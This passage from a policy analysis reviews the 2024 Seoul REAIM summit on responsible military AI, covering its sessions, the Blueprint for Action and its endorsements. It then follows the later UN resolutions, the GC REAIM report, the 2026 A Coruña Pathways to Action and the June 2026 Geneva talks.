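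To catch the bias before the army uses the software, testers need separate results for different groups. Suppose that in a test it wrongly flags 9 of 900 ordinary houses and 30 of 100 hostels. The error rate for hostels is 30 per cent, but the rate for all 1,000 buildings is just under 4 per cent, which might look tolerable. The estimate of two residents is a separate fault, perhaps because the software relies on housing records that omit temporary workers. An officer who believed both outputs would misjudge distinction and proportionality.

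Explainability matters when that officer has ten minutes to decide. A ranking of several hundred inputs would take too long to read. It would be more useful to learn that the phones account for most of the score, that nobody has seen weapons or radio equipment, and that the software did badly on hostels in testing. The officer could then send a drone for another look or ask someone who knows the town. But an officer who already thought prepaid phones were suspicious might find the explanation convincing.

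For accountability, the army has to name the person who approves or rejects the strike and record what that person saw and checked. If the army bombs the hostel, investigators should also look at who chose the phones as a sign, who accepted the test results and who allowed only ten minutes. All of these people would still be responsible for their decisions, whatever score the software gave.

### Algorithmic warfare, panel by panel

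Utrecht's session began with a discussion of innovation. According to Utrecht University, Sofia Romansky of GC REAIM was to moderate, and the speakers were to be Adam Hepworth, an Australian lieutenant colonel, and the academics Elke Schwarz and Marijn Hoijtink. HCSS reports that the panel mainly concluded that people need to discuss specific algorithms and their applications instead of AI in the abstract. The panel also wanted developers to consider ethics from the design stage, and it wanted accountability for the "innovation infrastructure", presumably the companies, laboratories and military programmes that build these systems. It warned that experimentation can produce more innovation without anyone deciding when it is responsible to use AI.

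The advice about specific algorithms is sound, but it may not go far enough. The same system can raise different legal problems depending on how a crew sets it up, as the Patriot's two modes show.

The second panel, on impact, included Hoijtink, Thompson Chengeta, Jessica Dorsey and Ingvild Bode. HCSS reports only that participants discussed the use of AI systems in war and lessons from it, but doesn't say what the lessons were. This is a serious gap, since the panel was meant to cover the effects on civilians.

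Dorsey then led a panel on regulation with Nehal Bhuta, Devyani Mehta and Jeroen van den Boogaard. They looked at how the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN General Assembly and other initiatives could complement one another. According to HCSS, participants agreed that applying legal concepts requires a technical understanding of what military AI can do. They also wanted to avoid duplicate resolutions and thought states could do more within the convention.

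### Legal review, testing, teaming and export controls

The public record of these four sessions contains only their titles, the names of some speakers, and a one-sentence aim for the session on export controls.

Rain Liivoja is the only panellist HCSS names for the session on Australian and French legal reviews. A legal review checks, before a state fields a weapon, whether its use would comply with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the treaty's parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether it covers decision-support systems. The Red Cross thinks states should review decision-support systems that are built into weapon platforms or that influence how forces use weapons.

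The Australian Defence Force held an expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in April 2024, its second in two years, and Liivoja co-wrote the report, according to barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024). The Australian half of the Seoul session may well have drawn on it, but there is no similar clue about what the French half drew on. Legal review has become one of the easier subjects in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes broad agreement on it, although states that wanted a ban at first doubted that reviews would do much to reduce the risks.

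Assaad, Hepworth and Yasmin Afina spoke at the session "Human-centered Test and Evaluation of Military AI". Three months later, Hepworth and four co-authors published a paper with nearly the same title, *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024), so the two are probably connected. The paper starts from the Blueprint's call for human-centric AI.

Afina's later work with Giacomo Persi Paoli, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), is more specific about what governments could do. It calls for buyers to require tests for bias and explainability, as well as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Developers would have to meet these standards to win a contract, so a government could impose them without waiting for a treaty. But internal controls vary between states, and a contract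 binds only the parties to it. SIPRI returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Netta Goussac and Boulanin.

Bhuta, Conn and Bode took part in the session on human-machine teaming, which used an interactive scenario that HCSS doesn't describe. A few months later, Bode (2025) wrote in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* about "distributed agency", in which people and machines share in decisions across many places and networked systems. She doesn't regard this as a straightforward problem with a solution. If she is right, having one person approve a strike at the end will not restore human control over everything that led up to it.

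SIPRI's Mark Bromley and Jules Palayer spoke at the export-control session, which aimed to explore how national and multilateral controls contribute to the responsible use of military AI. The session is not on HCSS's list.

### Paragraphs 7 to 12 of the Blueprint

The second part of the Blueprint covers most of these subjects. The states affirmed in paragraph 7 that military AI must comply with international law, and stressed in paragraph 8 the importance of national strategies, policies and, where appropriate, legislation. The more specific points leave much for each government to decide.

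| Subject | What the states agreed | What each state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, 9(c) | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Which person answers for what |
| Bias, 9(d) | Safeguards should reduce the risks | Which groups to test for and how much error to accept |
| Human involvement, 9(e) | Involvement must be "appropriate" | What counts as appropriate |
| Explainability, 9(f) | "Relevant personnel" should "adequately" understand outputs | Who is relevant and how much they need to know |
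| Testing, 10 | To hold further discussions on measures such as rigorous testing | Whether and how to test a particular system |
| Legal review, 11 | To encourage effective procedures | How to review, subject to existing legal duties |

The Blueprint's firmest wording is that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the software, but states had already accepted the same principle for autonomous weapons in Geneva by 2019. Liivoja notes that the Blueprint pairs "responsibility" with "accountability" without distinguishing them. He treats accountability as the looser idea of having to explain and justify one's conduct, and responsibility as involving blame for a wrongful act. In the hostel example, the clause would not help investigators choose between the officer, the developers and the commander who set the pace, so they would have to rely on existing criminal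 and military law.

Liivoja also doubts that "appropriate" human involvement clarifies the law, though the phrase does make clear that involvement begins with development and covers more than who fires the weapon. He suspects that no more precise rule would suit every system, and suggests that people should exercise whatever control and judgement they need to meet their legal obligations. This standard is circular, but a court could at least look to those obligations to apply it.

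Liivoja thinks the Blueprint is broader than existing law on bias because it covers malfunctions and unintended consequences of every kind, while international humanitarian law concentrates on harm to civilians in attacks. Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI wrote in December 2024 that bias did not appear in the outcome documents of intergovernmental discussions on military AI, but it appears in paragraphs 3 and 9 of the Blueprint.

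In the explainability clause, the states want personnel to be able to "trust" a system's outputs as well as understand them, although much of the research on decision support is about people trusting machines too much. The word "adequately" may be meant to cover this, but a warning about automation bias would have been clearer.

Paragraph 11 of the Blueprint only encourages the development of legal review procedures, though some accounts make it sound stronger. In *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*, an article reposted by johansen.se, Assaad lists "universal legal reviews" among the Blueprint's proposals, but paragraph 11 doesn't contain the word "universal". States that belong to Additional Protocol I already have to review new weapons, so for them the encouragement matters mainly for decision-support software, where it is unclear whether that duty applies.

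In paragraph 12, the states stressed that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and innovation and does not hamper them. This fits poorly with the Utrecht panel's warning about experimentation. A serious legal review or test will sometimes delay or stop a system, and the states didn't address what should happen then.

These six paragraphs leave out several of the sessions' concerns, including the speed of decisions, the surveillance needed for better data, and the different safeguards that autonomous weapons and decision support require. They also do not mention civilians, a central concern of the bias session and Utrecht's second panel. Export controls are absent too, even from paragraph 6, which is about keeping harmful AI from irresponsible actors.

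## What did the sessions say about governance, and what followed?

The summit's third round was on governance, but the fullest account of a governance discussion comes from a panel hosted the day before by the Carnegie Council and the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC).

### From principles to practice

Brianna Rosen asked the four speakers how governments could turn general principles for military AI into action. The Carnegie Council's web page for *Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) has the video, and Rosen's article for the Council gives the main arguments. She quotes the speakers one at a time and records little direct disagreement, but their priorities differed.

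Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London and a GC REAIM commissioner, doubted that talking about norms achieves much. He said it was easy to note concern and call for more trust, but hard to get far beyond that. Rosen thought Payne had captured the mood in the room. Payne also said the "grammar" of war had become uncertain, which makes it hard to know what the rules should cover.

Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, was more worried about losing time. He agreed that governance was important but said there was a race to innovate and "the first mover will assign those values". He wanted operators to experiment quickly with different governance models in a controlled environment. His argument assumes that other countries will copy the leader's rules along with its technology, but they could copy the technology and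 ignore the rules.

Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council, argued that transparency helps people trust AI systems, and that armed forces adopt systems faster when they trust them. This gives people who want fast adoption a reason to care about governance. Lyons agreed that trust is important. Bridgeman's argument is a good one for openness within an armed force or between allies, but it is weaker between rivals, who would want claims they could check and have reasons to hide how their own systems work.

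Toni Erskine of the Australian National University argued that states have "supplementary" responsibilities to create the conditions in which they can meet the duties they already accept under the UN Charter and international humanitarian law. For example, a government that must spare civilians would presumably have to train its officers suitably before a war. Erskine wanted a "coalition of the obligated" instead of a coalition of the willing. But a state that denies having an obligation can stay out of either kind of coalition, so her proposal doesn't solve Payne's problem.

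Rosen drew several practical steps from the discussion:

- Governments should publish their strategies, policies and laws on military AI, and declassify redacted versions of their rules for using it in intelligence and in decisions on the use of force.
- They should compile case studies of responsible use.
- They should work out together how international law applies to particular uses, in a form the public can debate.
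- They should require regular legal reviews and share good practice on them.

None of these steps needs a treaty. Rosen thought the history of drone warfare showed that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct might do more than new law, if armed forces trained people to follow them. On Just Security's podcast, she suggested copying the Oxford Process, in which lawyers examined how international law protects against particular kinds of cyber operation. She also wanted American diplomats to persuade more allies, including Israel, to join the US declaration on military AI.

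Her advice on priorities was less practical. She suggested starting with threats to nuclear deterrence, with harm AI is already causing in targeting, or with destabilising tools that terrorists could easily obtain, but concluded that policymakers had to do "everything, all at once".

### Regions, the roundtable and confidence-building

HCSS lists the titles and speakers of the other main governance sessions but doesn't describe the discussions. Yasmin Afina moderated "From Local to Global", on regional perspectives, and the panel included Brigadier General Pak Shun Ng, a GC REAIM commissioner. Afina had just written UNIDIR's report on the consultations that preceded the summit, so that report is the best guide to what she brought to the session.

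Afina found six points on which the regions broadly agreed: the opportunities AI offers, compliance with law and ethics, the human role in accountability, the involvement of companies and researchers, regional dialogue, and capacity-building. They differed in their local circumstances, legal traditions, risk priorities, resources and "desired endgame". In Latin America and the Caribbean, for instance, the consultation also covered policing, border security and organised crime. Afina thought most of these differences were harmless as long as states understood one another's reasons. That seems right for local priorities but optimistic for the endgame, because states that want binding rules and states that don't will eventually disagree over the text of any agreement.

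Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli both spoke at the session on the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE). UNIDIR launched this project with Microsoft in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, mainly for companies and researchers. A policy brief by UNIDIR lists the six priorities that participants chose:

- building a knowledge base
- building trust
- the human element in the use of AI
- data practices
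- managing systems throughout their life cycle
- destabilisation

UNIDIR wants the roundtable to be neutral and independent. This is harder to demonstrate because Microsoft is a partner in the project and helps fund the UNIDIR programme behind it.

Persi Paoli was also on the panel with Zena Assaad about confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread one another, such as explaining a national policy or agreeing whom to call if a system malfunctions. Rosen thought cyber security and nuclear arms control offered useful models. In the 2025 consultations, participants told UNIDIR that trust-building had to accompany capacity-building, and that this required neutral channels between states and with industry.

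Six commissioners took part in GC REAIM's own session, "The Current AI Governance Landscape: Looking into the Future". Denise Garcia, who had spoken on the same theme in the plenary, moderated. The panellists were Payne, Ng, Patricia Adusei-Poku, Bruce Watson and Jimena Viveros. The commission's views on governance are easier to find in the report it published a year later.

### Paragraphs 13 to 20 of the Blueprint

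The last part of the Blueprint is closest in content to the regional consultations. In paragraph 14, the states said that discussion should be open and inclusive because countries are at different stages of adopting AI and have different security concerns. In paragraph 15, they stressed capacity-building, especially in developing countries. In paragraph 16, they committed to strengthening international cooperation on capacity-building, but named no programme, budget or responsible body.

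In paragraph 17, the states acknowledged only that they needed further discussions on clear procedures for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging, deleting and protecting data. Afina had listed data governance among the subjects that needed more research, so there may have been little agreement to record.

Paragraph 19 lists existing forums, including REAIM, GC REAIM, the US declaration, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and two UN disarmament bodies, but omits the roundtable. The states said these efforts should complement one another but didn't say which forum should do what. In the regional consultations, states had asked for clear roles, and the Utrecht panel on regulation had warned against duplicate resolutions.

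The states encouraged confidence-building measures in paragraph 11, in the Blueprint's second part, but gave no examples. In the same paragraph, they invited companies, universities and others to circulate case studies, which is close to Rosen's second step. Her idea of agreeing on how the law applies to particular uses has no counterpart.

### The endorsements

*U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) reports that representatives of 96 countries attended. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. In South-East Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the document by January 2025, although Singapore had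 hosted the Asian consultation and co-hosted the summit with four other states.

The Canadian foundation suggests two reasons for China's refusal, though both are guesses. China may not have wanted limits on its military AI while American export controls were limiting its access to advanced chips. It also prefers UN-led processes to ones it sees as dominated by the West, and at the ministerial roundtable it pointed to its own 2023 initiative on AI governance. But China did not reject every political commitment on military AI. It had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, and two months after Seoul it agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden.

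Rosen reports that Chinese representatives at a breakout session she attended "privately expressed concern" about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. On the podcast she mentioned Israel's reported use of decision-support systems in targeting. She saw the Chinese concern as a sign that states shared a sense of urgency even when they could not agree on a text. She doesn't identify the session or the speakers, and there is no second source. Even if her account is accurate, it is easy for China to criticise another country's targeting, and doing so doesn't show that China would limit its own.

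Rosen also thought the split reflected a more "values-driven" approach in democracies than in authoritarian states. This explanation fits China's refusal better than those of India and Israel, both democracies.

### Assessments of the Blueprint

Rosen called the principles the "lowest common denominator" of agreement and, on the podcast, "quite banal". It is hard to call a demand that humans remain accountable bold, yet about a third of the governments at the summit did not endorse the principles. If the content was uncontroversial, many of these governments probably had other objections, such as the choice of forum or the short time some had to study the text.

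Persi Paoli called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and defended slow steps as a way to keep countries involved. Slow steps help diplomats more than they help people in a current war, but a stricter text with far fewer endorsements might not have helped those people either.

Manoj Harjani, who wrote the RSIS commentary, thought the document was a step forward but argued that it would achieve nothing unless countries committed resources. Only a few countries can carry out legal reviews, for example, and encouragement alone won't give the others the lawyers and engineers they need.

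Harjani proposed working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the five hosts. He also suggested that endorsing states could pay for GC REAIM to support the work, and that regional consultations could become permanent. He thought many countries would find it easier to fund regional bodies, where they have more influence, than a global one. His criticism is the most useful of the three because he proposed steps that governments can take and anyone can check.

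### The United Nations takes up the subject

On 16 October 2024, five weeks after the summit, 22 states led by the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists the United States and all five hosts of the Seoul summit among the sponsors. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) explains that the resolution, 79/239, asked the UN secretary-general to collect the views of states and others and write a report.

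The UN secretary-general published the resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, on 5 June 2025. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, it was his first report on military AI. The report summarises states' submissions, including the opportunities and challenges they saw, without binding any state to the summary.

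On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Assembly decided to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva, where states would discuss the report, proposals for new norms and possible next steps. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the next session. Klare reports that the five opponents in the earlier committee vote were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had sponsored the first resolution about a year earlier.

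The 167 votes are not directly comparable to the Blueprint's 61 endorsements, because a government can vote for a meeting without accepting any particular principle for its armed forces.

### GC REAIM's report

The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced *Responsible by Design* at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to HCSS, and the commission presented it at a UN side event on 16 October. The commission had held meetings in five regions since July 2024. It also asked outsiders to criticise drafts, and it thanks ministries from all five Seoul hosts and from Spain, the next host, for their comments.

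The report's central idea is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage. It has three guiding principles: international law applies, testing and development should be systematic throughout a system's life, and people should be able to exercise informed judgement. It also makes five core recommendations, which RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) summarises:

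- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility.
- Agree a legally binding rule that humans keep control of decisions to authorise nuclear weapons.
- Set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and build capacity.

The last three would need new agreements or institutions, and are much more ambitious than anything in the Blueprint. Persi Paoli welcomed the report at the UN event, saying that responsibility by design was a deliberate choice and that states could act on many of the proposals at home (GC REAIM). He was one of the commission's experts, so his praise isn't independent.

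### The third summit, in A Coruña

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay from the second half of 2025. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action, at the summit. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It does not include the United States, China, India or Israel.

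| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Waldersee writes that China stayed out of the 2023 text too, but RSIS and the Carnegie Council both report that China endorsed it.

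Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. Afina, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation supports Persi Paoli's case for slow steps, although the change in American policy makes it hard to tell how much the wording mattered.

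Competition from the United Nations may also have contributed. UNIDIR found in the 2025 consultations that many states preferred UN forums for talks between governments. RSIS rejects competition as an explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions as well as REAIM, but the sponsors' intentions don't determine where other governments prefer to negotiate.

### What the Pathways kept

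The REAIM (2026) text explicitly builds on the Blueprint and is more practical. It is also non-binding, and its recommendations follow the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable".

| Subject | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible | Humans remain responsible, with clear chains of command, records and investigations |
| Human involvement | Must be "appropriate" | Still "appropriate", depending on factors such as training and fatigue |
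| Testing | Discuss measures such as rigorous testing | Promote testing and make it part of procurement |
| Legal review | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews in line with existing obligations and national law |
| Data | Discuss rules for its whole life, from collection to deletion | Protect it from compromise and manipulation |
| Confidence-building | Encourage it | Share policies and review methods, hold exercises, explore visits, consider crisis communications |
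| Capacity-building | Strengthen cooperation | Use regional centres, knowledge hubs and directories of contacts |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement | Not mentioned |

The largest omission from the Pathways is the Blueprint's nuclear clause. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals, but that can't fully explain it, since the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all endorsed the clause in Seoul. The dispute over the UN's nuclear resolution two months earlier may have made the hosts reluctant to reopen the subject. The Pathways don't withdraw the Blueprint's commitment, but they don't extend it to states that joined only in 2026.

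According to RSIS, the Pathways take up only the first two of GC REAIM's core recommendations. The regional centres and contact directories are a modest, decentralised version of the expert network, but the Pathways don't include a permanent dialogue mechanism or the working groups and funding that Harjani proposed.

The text covers many themes of the Seoul sessions, including bias, explainability, testing, legal review, decision support and human-machine interaction. Its section on confidence-building encourages states to share their policies and their methods of legal review, which is part of what Rosen had asked for. The text does not cover cooperation on export controls, the combination of AI with biology and neurotechnology, or the loss of time for decisions. It adds the subject of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and warns that this could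 advance faster than methods for checking that systems are safe.

The third summit ended without a host for a fourth. RSIS thought any future meeting should focus on putting safeguards into practice, since three outcome documents already existed.

### The Geneva talks of June 2026

The UN talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed systems already in use, such as Maven, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and could cause escalation and civilian deaths. The Blueprint and the Pathways both list escalation as a risk, but neither mentions the loss of time for decisions.

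Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly.

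The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says there is a chance to turn these talks into a single, more permanent forum open to all states. It adds that this will probably be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.
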